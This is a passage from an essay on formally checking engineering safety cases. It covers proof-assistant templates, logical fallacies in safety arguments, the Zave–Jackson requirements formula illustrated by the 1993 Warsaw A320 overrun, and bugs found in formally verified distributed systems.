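The condition is easy to get backwards. *PLACIDUS* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2024) prints it in reverse, requiring the smaller sets to lie inside S. The single range from 0 to 0.5 litres satisfies that version but leaves most of the kettle untested. Reviewers evidently missed the slip, but Lean would reject any proof of the template from the reversed condition, because the theorem would be false.

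For hazards, the covering condition has the same limit as Rushby's "allhazards". Engineers can easily cover the hazards they have found by writing one subclaim for each, but Lean cannot check whether they have found them all.

### Four subclaims about an alarm

Murphy and colleagues also have a template for model checking. A model checker is a program that examines every possible run of a model and looks for one that violates a given formula. In their example, the top claim is about the behaviour of a hypothetical system with an alarm, and it has four subclaims:

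- A model represents the system's behaviour.
- A formula correctly expresses the required property.
- The model checker found no violation of the formula in the model.
- The model checker is sound, meaning that if it finds no violation, there is none.

The first two premises are the subclaims that were left to reviewers in Tokeneer. The third is the output of a model checker. The fourth is a claim about the model checker, and could in principle be proved as a theorem if someone verified the model checker. Lean proves that the four premises together entail the top claim, but it doesn't support the first premise, which has no support in the example diagram either.

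The 2025 paper by Murphy and colleagues has a version with only three subclaims. Its top claim is now that whenever the model reaches an alarm, it eventually reaches a safe state. Because this claim is about the model, the version omits the claim that the model represents the system. This makes the logic simpler, but the link between the model and the machine has to be established elsewhere in the case.

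The proof of this version is short. Write Exec(M) for all possible runs of the model M, Words(ψ) for all runs that satisfy the formula ψ, and Good for all runs in which every alarm is followed by a safe state. The proof establishes

```
Exec(M) ⊆ Words(ψ) ⊆ Good
```

The first inclusion follows from the model checker's result and the checker's soundness. The second is the subclaim that the formula correctly expresses the property. Together they imply that every run of the model is good.

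The second inclusion is false as printed, although the paper supports it with expert opinion. The formula requires that whenever there is an alarm, there is "eventually" a safe state, and in temporal logic "eventually" normally includes the present moment. The definition of a good run, however, requires a safe state strictly later than the alarm. A run whose only alarm occurs in a safe state, with no safe state after it, therefore satisfies the formula but isn't good.

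The mismatch is harmless in a model where no state is both an alarm and safe, and it is easy to repair. Once both sides of the subclaim are formalized, a program could find the mismatch, but someone still has to decide which side matches what the engineers meant by "eventually".

In the Toronto group's 2024 version, the evidence for a claim is a Lean proof of it, which suits a mathematical result but not a test log or an expert's opinion. The 2025 paper allows any kind of evidence and assumes that someone can always decide, manually or automatically, whether it is adequate. The group proves that if all the evidence is adequate and every step is valid, the top claim is true. The proof takes the judgements of adequacy as given, as with Rushby's approvals.

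### One case for 36 pumps

Manufacturers often sell a family of related products with different features. Writing a separate safety case for each is laborious, and n optional features give up to 2ⁿ products. *PLACIDUS* is a method for writing one case that covers the whole family.

Its main idea is "lifting". Suppose f is an analysis of a single product, and F is an analysis of a whole family x. F is a lift of f if, for every permitted combination of features c,

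```
F(x)|c = f(x|c)
```

where "|c" means picking out the product with those features. Analysing the family and then picking out one product has to give the same answer as picking out the product first and analysing it alone. Murphy and colleagues apply the same idea to templates. They proved in Lean that if a template is valid for single products and they have lifted it correctly, it is valid for the family wherever its condition holds for every product.

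They tried this on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. Their model has six optional features, which would allow 64 combinations. Two rules cut the number to 36: a pump that handles several drugs must check which drug is loaded, and a pump with a programmable rate must monitor the rate. The top claim is that after an alarm, the pump gives no dose until someone has cleared it.

A search of the model returned all the alarm states and the features each depends on, and the case gives each alarm its own subclaim. For the excessive dose rate alarm, a single model-checking run covered every pump in the family that monitors the rate and found no violations.

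The method worked on a small example, but Murphy and colleagues still had to supply other evidence, including evidence that the formula correctly expresses the claim about the alarm. The modelling tool was not connected to the Lean proofs, so people had to verify each template in advance. The group acknowledges that it designed the case to demonstrate the method, and that real industrial processes may be harder to formalize.

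The 2025 paper covers changes to the family, such as when the manufacturer adds a feature. It defines an analysis that identifies which parts of the case may be out of date, and for which products. The group implemented this in its tool and evaluated it by developing a case for a family of medical devices and then changing the family. This addresses a weakness of safety cases, since an argument about last year's pump may no longer hold. But the analysis starts from changes to the model, so it won't detect that doctors have begun to use an unchanged pump in a new way.

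### From proofs to safety cases

Other researchers have worked in the opposite direction, starting from a proof. In *Deriving Safety Cases from Automatically Constructed Proofs* (2009), Basir, Denney and Fischer converted proofs found by an automated theorem prover into safety case diagrams. They chose natural deduction, a style of proof fairly close to human reasoning, and replaced each proof step with a matching piece of diagram. They also left out steps that were only logical bookkeeping, which made the diagrams smaller.

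A safety case written in a proof assistant lets a reader see the structure of the proof and the assumptions it depends on. But the proof contains only formulas and the steps between them. People have to explain what the formulas mean in English, why the assumptions are acceptable, and why the formal property amounts to safety. These explanations are again the first two subclaims of the Tokeneer pattern.

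AdvoCATE, a tool for building GSN diagrams, does something similar with software. According to Murphy and colleagues, it uses AutoCert to check code against formal specifications and inserts the results into the safety case with a fixed template.

The newest work of this kind, *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026), automates most of the work of turning a requirement into evidence. An engineer enters the requirement by filling in one of nine sentence templates. Software converts the sentence into a formal statement and passes it to the model checker FDR, the probabilistic model checker PRISM or Isabelle. The result goes into the safety case as evidence in SACM format. If the robot's software changes, the system can rerun the checks and update the case.

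The group tried this on a robot that removes screws, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle, a mail delivery robot and a high-voltage controller that could cause a fire. The checks can be large, with one in the paper covering 210,022 states and about 4.7 million transitions between them.

Filling in the sentence templates is the only step people still do by hand. Yan and colleagues expect engineers to make mistakes, such as naming the wrong event, choosing the wrong scope or filling in a template incorrectly, but consider these manageable. They point out that engineers no longer need to know the model checkers' languages. But engineers do have to understand the model of the robot's software.

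Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the conversion to formal statements correct, because the sentence templates had no exact meaning beforehand to check it against. The formal statement defines what the sentence means. They rely on earlier literature and their case studies to show that these definitions are appropriate.

Translating an English requirement into the template can lose part of its meaning, as the running example of a robot that searches for dangerous gas shows. In English, the requirement is that if the robot detects a dangerous gas, it "shall flag" the detection by dropping a flag. In the template, this becomes "When sys::stop.in occurs, sys::flag.out shall also be seen", which refers to a stop signal inside the software instead of the gas. If the part of the software that analyses the air never sends the signal, the robot can drive through a cloud of gas without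 violating the formal requirement.

The formal statement is also weaker than the template sentence. FDR checks it by comparing sequences of events. After the stop signal, the statement allows only further stop signals until the flag drops, but it doesn't require the flag to drop, so a robot that froze after receiving the signal would pass. The example separately requires that the software never deadlock, which would rule out the frozen robot. But software that kept accepting stop signals forever and never dropped the flag would satisfy both requirements.

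## Which errors machine checking finds and which it misses

Lean would reject the decomposition template if its covering condition were reversed, because the theorem would be false. But a model checker accepts the gas requirement in which a stop signal stands in for dangerous gas. Philosophers make a similar distinction between errors of reasoning. A formal fallacy is a flaw in an argument's form, so it would still be visible if someone replaced every name with a meaningless symbol. An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean or what the world is like, so nobody can find it from the form alone.

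### Errors of form

A textbook that Graydon draws on lists eight formal fallacies. One is affirming the consequent: "If the software has no faults, it passes its tests. It passes its tests. Therefore it has no faults." A solver finds a counterexample in which the software passes its tests but has a fault, perhaps one that no test triggers. Denying the antecedent is similar: "If the sensor fails, the train stops. The sensor has not failed, so the train will not stop."

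Three more involve statements about "all" or "no" members of a group:

- False conversion turns "all approved pumps have alarms" into "all pumps with alarms are approved".
- An undistributed middle term links two groups because both belong to a third: "All approved pumps have alarms, and all pumps on this ward have alarms, so all pumps on this ward are approved."
- Illicit distribution of an end term stretches a conclusion too far: "All approved pumps have alarms, and no pump on this ward is approved, so no pump on this ward has an alarm."

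The list also includes conclusions that contradict a premise. A prover rejects all of these if the premises are consistent. But an ordinary proof check misses begging the question and incompatible premises, because arguments with those flaws are valid.

Begging the question means assuming what one set out to show. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a small drone: "The battery won't fail if the battery works correctly." If both halves mean the same thing, the argument has the form "A, therefore A", which is logically valid, so a prover will accept it. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), the review criteria for GSN treat circular arguments as structural errors. A tool has to check for circularity separately, by looking for a loop in the diagram or for the conclusion among the axioms of the proof. This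 check can miss the error if an engineer uses two symbols for the same claim, say "battery_ok" and "no_battery_failure", and adds an axiom that the first implies the second.

Incompatible premises are more dangerous, because any conclusion follows from them. When an engineer gives a solver such premises and the negation of a conclusion, the solver reports a contradiction whatever the conclusion is, and this looks just like a proof. To catch the mistake, someone has to run the solver on the premises alone. Rushby wants this kind of check after every change to the defeaters.

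The same human mistake can be a formal fallacy or an informal one, depending on how the engineer writes it down. Another example from Gohar and colleagues is the argument that a drone is safe because it has a collision avoidance system. If the engineer writes "safe ⇒ avoidance", meaning that a safe drone must have such a system, then deriving "safe" from "avoidance" is the formal fallacy of affirming the consequent. If the engineer instead writes "avoidance ⇒ safe", the proof is valid and the mistake is an informal fallacy.

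Informal fallacies can have the same form as good reasoning. In Graydon's example, a householder opens the garage, sees no car and soundly concludes that there is no car inside. An engineer who concludes that a system has no further hazards because nobody has reported any also argues from a lack of evidence, but may not have looked for them. A machine would need information about how thorough the search was to tell the two arguments apart.

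### The Desert Bank

Graydon illustrates the problem with three lines of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, about a fictional company called the Desert Bank. In the notation of the control-system example, and with different names for the two relations, they amount to:

```
instance(desert_bank, bank)
next_to(bank, river)
instance(X, Z) AND next_to(Z, Y)  IMPLIES  next_to(X, Y)
```

In English, the program's two facts are that the Desert Bank is a bank and that a bank is next to a river. Its rule is that if X is a Z and a Z is next to Y, then X is next to Y. When asked whether the Desert Bank is next to a river, Prolog applies the rule with "desert_bank" for X and "river" for Y, and looks for a suitable Z. The symbol "bank" satisfies both conditions, so Prolog answers yes.

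The answer is false, although each line seems true. A human reader takes "bank" to mean a financial institution in the first line and the side of a river in the second. This is equivocation, which Aristotle described in about 350 BCE. The Prolog program uses one symbol for both meanings, and renaming it "q7" throughout would not change the answer. If the symbol has a single meaning, one of the first two lines is false. The argument is therefore valid but has a false premise, and the error is in the link between the symbol and the English word.

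A typed language can block this proof. The engineer declares what sort of thing each symbol stands for, and the checker rejects formulas that mix the sorts. Suppose the engineer declares that "instance" relates a company to a kind of company, and that "next_to" relates two landforms. Then "bank" cannot appear in both of the first two lines. The checker also rejects the rule, because X would have to be both a company and a landform. The engineer has to introduce a second symbol for the side of a river, and the proof no longer works.

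But the engineer who chose those types had already noticed the distinction. Another engineer might declare everything a "place", which is reasonable because a bank branch has a location and could be next to a river. The program then passes the type check and gives the same false answer. Separate types for individuals and kinds would make the checker reject the program, but for a reason unrelated to the ambiguity. The engineer would naturally fix that error by writing "every bank is next to some river", which brings back the false conclusion.

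Types catch crude mix-ups. Graydon cites Matsuno and Taguchi's example of someone entering "Railway hazards" where the name of a system belongs in a GSN template. In Rushby's second PVS version of the control-system argument, severities and integrity levels have different types, so nobody can enter "IL4" as the severity of H2. A type for yearly probabilities would also prevent an engineer from entering an hourly one.

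Two different quantities of the same type can still share a name. Suppose one team measures a car's stopping distance from where the driver presses the pedal, and another measures it from where the brakes engage. Both distances are in metres, so a type checker would not report an error.

### Forty-five fallacies in three safety cases

How much this matters depends on which fallacies engineers commit. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues reviewed three public safety cases to find out. The first was for a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The second was for a radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, a Swiss rock formation. The store must meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years. The third was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering all the airspace of EUROCONTROL,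 the European air traffic organization.

Two of the researchers read each case independently, marked what they thought was faulty reasoning, and then agreed on a joint list. It contained 45 fallacies of seven kinds:

| Fallacy | Vertical distance | Waste store | Whole airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Fallacious use of language | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
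| Omission of key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Hasty inductive generalization | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fallacy of composition | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The totals need careful interpretation because all but one of the 16 "wrong reasons" came from a single inference repeated in the vertical-distance case. Three cases are also a small sample, and the team chose them partly because people without expertise in the field could follow them.

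The two readers often disagreed. By their tallies, only 8 of the 45 fallacies were flagged by both. In the vertical-distance case, each found two ambiguous passages, but not the same two. One reader stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few instances, while the other marked every one.

Sokolsky, Lee and Heimdahl cited the review as evidence that logical fallacies are common in safety cases and that formalization would catch them. Their argument works only if the common fallacies are formal ones, and Graydon replied that none of the seven kinds of fallacy in the review is strictly formal.

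The counts are weaker evidence against formalization than they look, because arguments in English leave so much unstated that they are seldom exact enough to contain a formal fallacy. For example, "The training has been specified, so its design is valid" is missing a premise. Anyone translating it into logic has to supply that premise, and the value of formalization depends on what happens when they do.

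### What formalization would do to each kind

A prover deals best with drawing the wrong conclusion, where the premises do not support what the engineer infers from them. It refuses the step. But the engineer can get the proof through by adding a rule, and Graydon gives an example of a bad one:

```
code_reviewed ∧ unit_tests_passed ⇒ meets_deadlines
```

With this axiom, one can prove that any program that passes its review and unit tests meets its deadlines, even if nobody has timed it. Formalizing the argument has moved the fallacy from the reasoning into an axiom, where it is harder to notice.

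Using the wrong reasons is similar, but formalization could help more here. One claim in the vertical-distance case was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid. Three of its four premises stated only that someone had specified some aspect of the training. To use those three in a proof, an engineer would have to write "if someone has specified the training, its design is valid". Few reviewers would accept that sentence once they saw it by itself. An inference that an argument uses fifteen times could also become one general axiom, which reviewers would judge once. The reader who gave up marking the repeated inference would then have had to mark it only once. This is probably the largest gain that formalization could have brought in the three cases, but it depends on a plainly worded axiom. If the engineer writes "good_doc(training_doc) IMPLIES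 valid(training)", the bad reason looks like any other approval.

Red herrings, irrelevant premises that distract the reader, have no effect on a prover. PVS lists the axioms it used, so a reviewer can see that the irrelevant ones played no part. However, an engineer might assert a rule that gives an irrelevant premise a role in the proof. Graydon adds that if a program also calculates how confident people should be in the conclusion, such a rule would raise that figure without justification. Names can also mislead, since a symbol called "healthy_battery" might mean only that a battery looks new.

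The ten fallacious uses of language were all ambiguities. A formal argument can still be ambiguous if the English that explains its symbols is ambiguous. Gohar and colleagues give the example of telling a drone pilot to use a battery "fresh off the charger", which doesn't specify how long it was charging. The formula "fresh(battery)" keeps the ambiguity, while "charge(battery) ≥ 95%" removes it. An engineer may notice the problem when choosing a formula, but the checker accepts either one.

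A hasty generalization draws too broad a conclusion from a few cases, for example that a drone has enough power for an eight-minute flight because of its battery use on two one-minute flights. A prover will reject the step from two flights to all flights. The engineer can then assert the generalization as a rule or leave it in a document that a reviewer approves. An explicit rule at least gives reviewers a definite sentence to challenge, but if the generalization stays in the document, formalization has only moved the fallacy out of the logic.

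The fallacy of composition is to assume that a whole has some property because its parts do. The whole-airspace study argued that the airspace was safe because each region was, and overlooked handovers of aircraft between controllers in neighboring regions. The Toronto group's decomposition template would not help if the engineer defined "the airspace is safe" as "every region is safe", because the regions cover the airspace and the proof would succeed. The prover would expose the fallacy only if the definition of safety also covered handovers, since the proof would then fail until someone added a premise about them.

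Omission of key evidence is the hardest error for a machine to find, since the check depends on specifying which evidence is key. The Opalinus Clay case stated that uncertainties had been treated pessimistically, but gave no evidence of this. It also explained how a panel of experts had chosen which scenarios to consider, but not which ones they had rejected or why. A rule requiring a list of rejected scenarios would make the proof fail without one, but a person has to think of the rule. Omissions are easier to find when a standard provides the rules. *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations* (Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez) deals with arguments that a developer followed the process in a standard. A machine could compare the evidence in such a case with the standard's list, though the paper cautions that arguments about process cannot ensure that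 the evidence is sufficient for the claim.

Finding informal fallacies therefore still requires some review beyond proof checking. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues call manual review expensive and labour-intensive and propose software to help with it. Researchers have more recently turned to language models, prompting Graydon and Lehman (2025) to ask, in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, whether there was "any science behind the buzz".

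### Twenty proposals for formal arguments

Graydon had asked much the same question about formal logic. For a 2015 survey, Graydon searched four digital libraries for "formal safety argument" and "formal security argument", looking at no more than the first sixty results when a search returned very many. Screening titles and abstracts left 72 papers, and reading the full texts left 20. One person selected the papers, so some may have been missed, but the aim was only to identify what kinds of proposal existed.

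Six of the twenty papers claimed or implied that machine checking justifies more confidence in an argument's conclusion. None had substantial evidence of this, or even of a problem that formalization could solve. Only Rushby acknowledged that the benefits were a hypothesis and called for experiments.

Four papers proposed exact rules for the syntax of diagrams but gave no evidence that engineers often break such rules or that a simple manual review would miss violations. Formal rules can also be wrong. Denney, Pai and Whiteside wrote a formal version of GSN's syntax in which a goal may not connect to another goal, although GSN explicitly allows this. A program that enforced their rule would reject most ordinary GSN diagrams.

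Haley and colleagues came closest to trying formal arguments on practitioners. They split an argument about security requirements into a formal "outer" argument and informal "inner" arguments that support its premises. In one example, the outer argument has the premise that anyone who provides human resources credentials works in human resources. The inner argument supports this premise with the claim that staff hand over the credentials in person, and includes the objection that a member of the department might be dishonest. Some of the group's industrial partners saw no use for the outer argument and wanted to go straight to the inner arguments. Haley and colleagues answered that the outer argument supplies the assumptions that the inner ones test. Graydon objects that this doesn't explain why the outer argument has to be formal.

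### What it costs the readers

Translating an argument into logic takes time, but Graydon fears that fewer people will read the result, which could be a bigger problem. If managers and engineers misunderstand a formal safety case, and this causes more safety errors than the checker finds, formalization makes the system less safe.

One of the surveyed papers shows how much it can demand of a reader. Brunel and Cazin translated the claim that a drone's "Detect and Avoid function is correct" into temporal logic. As Graydon quotes it, the formula is

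```
G (d_obstacle < d_min) → ((d_obstacle ≠ 0) U (d_obstacle > d_min))
```

Here G means "always" and U means "until". Brunel and Cazin presumably meant that whenever an obstacle is too close, the drone gets clear of it without hitting it. By the usual conventions, however, G applies only to the bracket that follows it, so the formula is satisfied if there is any moment when the obstacle is not too close. A drone that starts well clear of an obstacle and later flies straight into it therefore satisfies the formula. Another pair of brackets would fix this, but a manager is unlikely to notice that it is missing. Brunel and Cazin were aware of the general problem, and wrote that the people to convince are the certification authority, "not a specialist of temporal logic".

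Practitioners value safety cases that are clearly structured and easy to understand, and formal logic would put those qualities at risk. In interviews for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), seven participants said that the clear structure of a safety case helps developers and assessors communicate, and four praised the diagrams as easy to understand. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) calls fully formal notations "unmanageable in practice" and says that industry typically uses free text. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* and found that the most common methods were review, defeaters and checklists. The obstacles to assessing confidence included extra work and inadequate guidance, and a proof assistant would make both worse unless its users had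 a lot of help.

None of this measures how much understanding readers lose when an argument is put in formal notation. There is some older evidence that people who can read formal notation still reason badly with it. Loomes and Vinter (1996), in *Formal methods*, reported preliminary experiments and suggested that people make similar errors with formal descriptions and with logical statements in ordinary language. Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, followed this up with a series of studies using Z, the notation in which the original Tokeneer developers wrote their specification. A prover does not protect against an engineer confusing "if A then B" with "if B then A" while writing an axiom, because it uses the axiom as written.

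### Five experiments

Graydon proposed five ways to find out whether formalization is worth its cost:

- One group of volunteers reviews an argument for informal fallacies only, and another for formal ones as well. The experimenters compare the time taken and count the formal fallacies that people miss.
- Volunteers translate an argument into logic while experimenters measure how long it takes, allowing for practice and previous training.
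- People from the various professions that use safety cases read a formal or an informal version. The experimenters compare reading speed and comprehension.
- Volunteers fill in argument templates with or without a tool that checks the entries, and the experimenters compare the number of defects.
- Assessors judge whether evidence is good enough, using a formal or an informal argument. The experimenters compare how long they take and how far they agree.

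How good evidence must be depends on which claims rely on it. In a GSN diagram, an assessor can trace the arrows from a test result up to the claims it supports. Rushby instead proposes deleting the corresponding premise and seeing which proofs fail. But Graydon notes that Rushby doesn't explain how this would work when the error is a matter of degree, as when a program runs slightly more slowly than the tests indicated.

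The experiments don't measure what may be the main benefit, which is that people notice flaws while translating an argument into logic. When Rushby translated Holloway's argument, he, not PVS, found the loose paragraph about integrity levels while trying to write the axioms. An experiment could test this effect by having one group translate an argument into logic while another spends the same time rereading it in English, then comparing how many informal flaws each group finds.

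No controlled study since 2015 appears to have tested whether formalizing a safety argument helps people find errors, review it faster or understand it. The closest is *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), which tested whether the notation influences the structure of a safety argument. That experiment is relevant to how people write arguments, but it doesn't show whether using a proof checker is worth the effort. Greenwell and colleagues planned trials with students and engineers to test whether their list of fallacies helps reviewers, not whether formal logic does.

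### The case for checking anyway

Formalization may still have benefits despite the lack of trials, and its supporters offer two arguments for it. Rushby reports having been "repeatedly humbled" by theorem provers, which found flaws in arguments that had seemed "either cast iron, or obvious". If experts in logic make such mistakes, people who write safety cases presumably do too. Rushby also suggests imagining a sound safety case with a small change that makes it unsound, and asking how likely a human reviewer would be to notice.

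The flaws that humbled Rushby, however, were in formal verification, where the proofs are much more intricate than the "large, but simple" arguments expected in safety cases. Rushby admitted that he did not know whether unsound reasoning threatens real safety cases. The disagreement between Greenwell's two readers does show that human review is unreliable, as Rushby argues, but they disagreed about informal fallacies. According to Graydon, nobody knows how often reviewers miss formal ones.

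The other reply is that a machine check lets people concentrate on the premises. Rushby argues that once the prover has confirmed that the conclusion follows, reviewers can examine each assumption and each piece of evidence in isolation, which would help greatly with a safety case thousands of pages long. Graydon replies that premises cannot always be judged in isolation. For example, engineers might measure a program's running time on the false assumption that nothing ever interrupts it. The measurement itself may be good, but a reviewer has to see how the argument uses it to know whether the missing interruptions matter.

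A more careful premise would partly solve this. If it reads "the task takes at most 20 milliseconds when nothing interrupts it", the prover cannot use the figure until someone adds a premise that nothing interrupts it. A reviewer can then judge the two premises separately. Rushby sees the same advantage in systems designed to survive component failures. To verify such a design formally, engineers have to state exactly which failures it can survive, whereas an informal argument may leave this vague and their probability estimates may be too optimistic. But this works only for conditions that someone remembers to write down. Reviewers who read premises one at a time may not notice a missing condition, so at least one reviewer still has to read the whole argument.

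Rushby's later work is easier for non-specialists to read. In the version of Assurance 2.0 that Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) summarize, claims are statements in natural language, and engineers build arguments from only five kinds of block. Each claim is "atomic", meaning that the logic treats it as a single unit. Managers and maintenance engineers can read such claims, but the checker, like Isabelle with claims in English, cannot detect that two of them contradict each other unless someone adds a rule that they do.

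## How facts about the world enter a safety argument, and why they resist formalization

A proof checker accepts an axiom about a real system just as it accepts arithmetic, even if the axiom is false. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system should achieve, has a formula that shows where such axioms enter an argument.

### Domain knowledge, specification and requirement

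Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the framework behind the formula in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". They separate the machine, which is the computer system someone is going to build, from the environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course notes based on the paper, defines the environment as the part of the real world that is relevant to the project. The formula is:

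```
K, S ⊢ R
```

R is the requirement, which states what should be true in the environment. S is the specification, which states what the machine must do with its inputs and outputs. K is domain knowledge, meaning what is true of the environment whatever the machine does. The turnstile symbol, ⊢, means that R can be derived from K and S together. According to Zave, the framework makes it possible to state exactly when requirements engineering is complete. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the formula to students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" in *A reference model for requirements engineering*.

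Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* shows why K is necessary with the example of a car that releases its own handbrake. The requirement is that the handbrake releases when the engine speeds up. The specification is that the software sets "handBrakeCtrl" to "off" when "motor.Regime" is "up". The requirement is about an engine and a brake, while the specification is about two variables, so neither implies the other. K has to supply two links: the sensor reports "up" when the engine speeds up, and the brake releases when "handBrakeCtrl" is "off". With both links, the requirement follows from the specification. If a cable snaps, the second link becomes false even though the program is unchanged.

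Van Lamsweerde distinguishes several kinds of statement that can supply such links. Domain properties hold because of natural laws. Domain hypotheses, such as the assumption that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°, usually hold but might not. Expectations are about how people or other components should behave, such as drivers pressing the accelerator when they want to start. The machine cannot enforce an expectation, so someone may have to write a procedure or train the drivers. In a proof assistant, all three would simply be axioms.

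### The Warsaw overrun

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. It ran off the end of the runway, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died. The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift and so put more of the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Reverse thrust in flight would be catastrophic, so the reversers stay shut until the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers, which have a looser rule, extend if the pilots have selected them and either both shock absorbers are compressed or the wheels on both main gears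 are turning faster than 72 knots.

In logic, the argument that the spoilers will work looks like this:

```
K:  landed  IMPLIES  (compressed OR spinning)
S:  selected AND (compressed OR spinning)  IMPLIES  extend
R:  selected AND landed  IMPLIES  extend
```

Here "landed" means that the aircraft is running along the runway on at least one main gear. Suppose the pilots have selected the spoilers and the aircraft has landed. By K, the shock absorbers are compressed or the wheels are spinning. By S, the spoilers then extend, as R requires. A solver would confirm this derivation at once.

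The flight recorder showed what happened instead:

| Event | Seconds after first contact | Metres from start of runway | Ground speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right main gear touches | 0 | 770 | 170 |
| Nose gear touches | 3 | 1,028 | 164 |
| Left main gear registers contact | 9 | 1,525 | 154 |
| Spoilers fully extended | 11 | 1,680 | 148 |
| Reversers at full power | 14 | 1,900 | 132 |
| End of runway | 31 | 2,800 | 72 |
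| Embankment | 34 | 2,890 | 58 |

For nine seconds "landed" was true while "compressed" and "spinning" were both false, so K was false. S remained true, because the system kept the spoilers in, as its rule required. The textbook *Software Engineering* notes in its section on *Reliability requirements* that the inquiry found no errors in the control system. The derivation was still valid, but R was false, and the aircraft used 755 metres of runway before the spoilers and reversers began to move.

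The two signals failed for different reasons. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, reconstructed the landing from the official report, estimating the missing aerodynamic figures. At 152 knots the wings still carried about 51.5 tonnes, which left only 7.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 tonnes needed to compress both shock absorbers. The runway had about 3 mm of standing water and three of the four main tyres were badly worn, so the wheels aquaplaned and did not reach the required speed.

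The high landing speed undermined both signals in K. It kept weight off the shock absorbers, and a lightly loaded tyre aquaplanes more easily. The "or" therefore gave less protection than it seems to, even though either signal is enough to satisfy it.

A more accurate axiom would include a condition on speed. Leyman calculated that the braking logic works up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots if they expected wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. Leyman considered the remaining three-knot margin too small in winds that could reach 30 knots. The crew crossed the start of the runway about 29 knots above the normal speed, with a tailwind well over the permitted 10 knots. In van Lamsweerde's terms, K depended on an expectation about pilots that the crew did not meet.

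People disagree about how much blame the braking logic deserves. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and said that the aircraft's design had also affected the crew's actions. According to Ladkin (1996), Leyman, who had worked on the A320's landing gear, rejected the idea that undesirable behaviour is automatically a design fault, because users must also use a system reasonably. But Leyman's figures suggest that without the delay the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 metres, just before the end of the runway. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) count the logic as one of many causes, each necessary for the accident. The formula K, S ⊢ R shows that a check of the software against S would have found nothing wrong, though it cannot settle who was to blame.

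### Outer and inner arguments

The split that Haley and colleagues make between a formal outer argument and informal inner ones fits the formula. Their work builds on Zave and Jackson's, and the three parts of their human resources example are:

- S: The system shows personnel records only to people who provide human resources credentials.
- K: Anyone who provides these credentials works in human resources.
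- R: Only people who work in human resources see the records.

The outer argument derives R from K and S, and the inner argument supports K. Haley and colleagues call K a trust assumption, a premise about the environment that the analyst has decided to rely on.

An inner argument for the spoilers might begin with the claim that a landed aircraft rests its weight on its wheels, which compresses the shock absorbers. One objection is that a fast aircraft still has a lot of lift. The reply is that its wheels will be spinning, and the objection to that is that they may not spin on a flooded runway. This ordinary engineering discussion gets to the cause of the accident in four steps.

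No solver could have found those objections in the outer argument, because that argument has no terms for lift or water. Engineers can add the terms, but only after someone has thought of the objection. Writing an objection into the inner argument doesn't change the outer one, so the proof about the spoilers still succeeds until somebody edits or removes K.

### Sixteen bugs in verified software

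Warsaw is a single case, and nobody had published a formal proof about those spoilers. Software with machine-checked proofs provides more systematic evidence. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. In a distributed system, several computers work together and must agree on the data even when messages go missing or one of them crashes. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

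The group reviewed the code and tested it, partly with a tool that duplicated network messages and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Verdi | Chapar | IronFleet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Specification | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shim layer is the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Its bugs came from false assumptions about these two, which the proofs relied on as part of the background knowledge K. Verdi's server assumed that a single call to the operating system would return a client's entire request, and it crashed because the call sometimes returned only part. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, which can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite newer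 data with older data.

One of the eleven bugs involved code generated from the verified part of Verdi, whose proof did not cover memory use. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function in this code ran out of memory and crashed the server that was helping it catch up.

The specification bugs were errors in R. IronFleet's code made sure that a repeated request took effect only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission, and that their understanding of the correctness property did not include this guarantee. Chapar had a plainer error, in a test that was supposed to check that a photo existed. The test instead checked a condition that the program had just established, so it could never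 fail. Two of the three bugs in the verification tools could make them accept an incorrect program, in which case the entailment marked by the turnstile may not hold.

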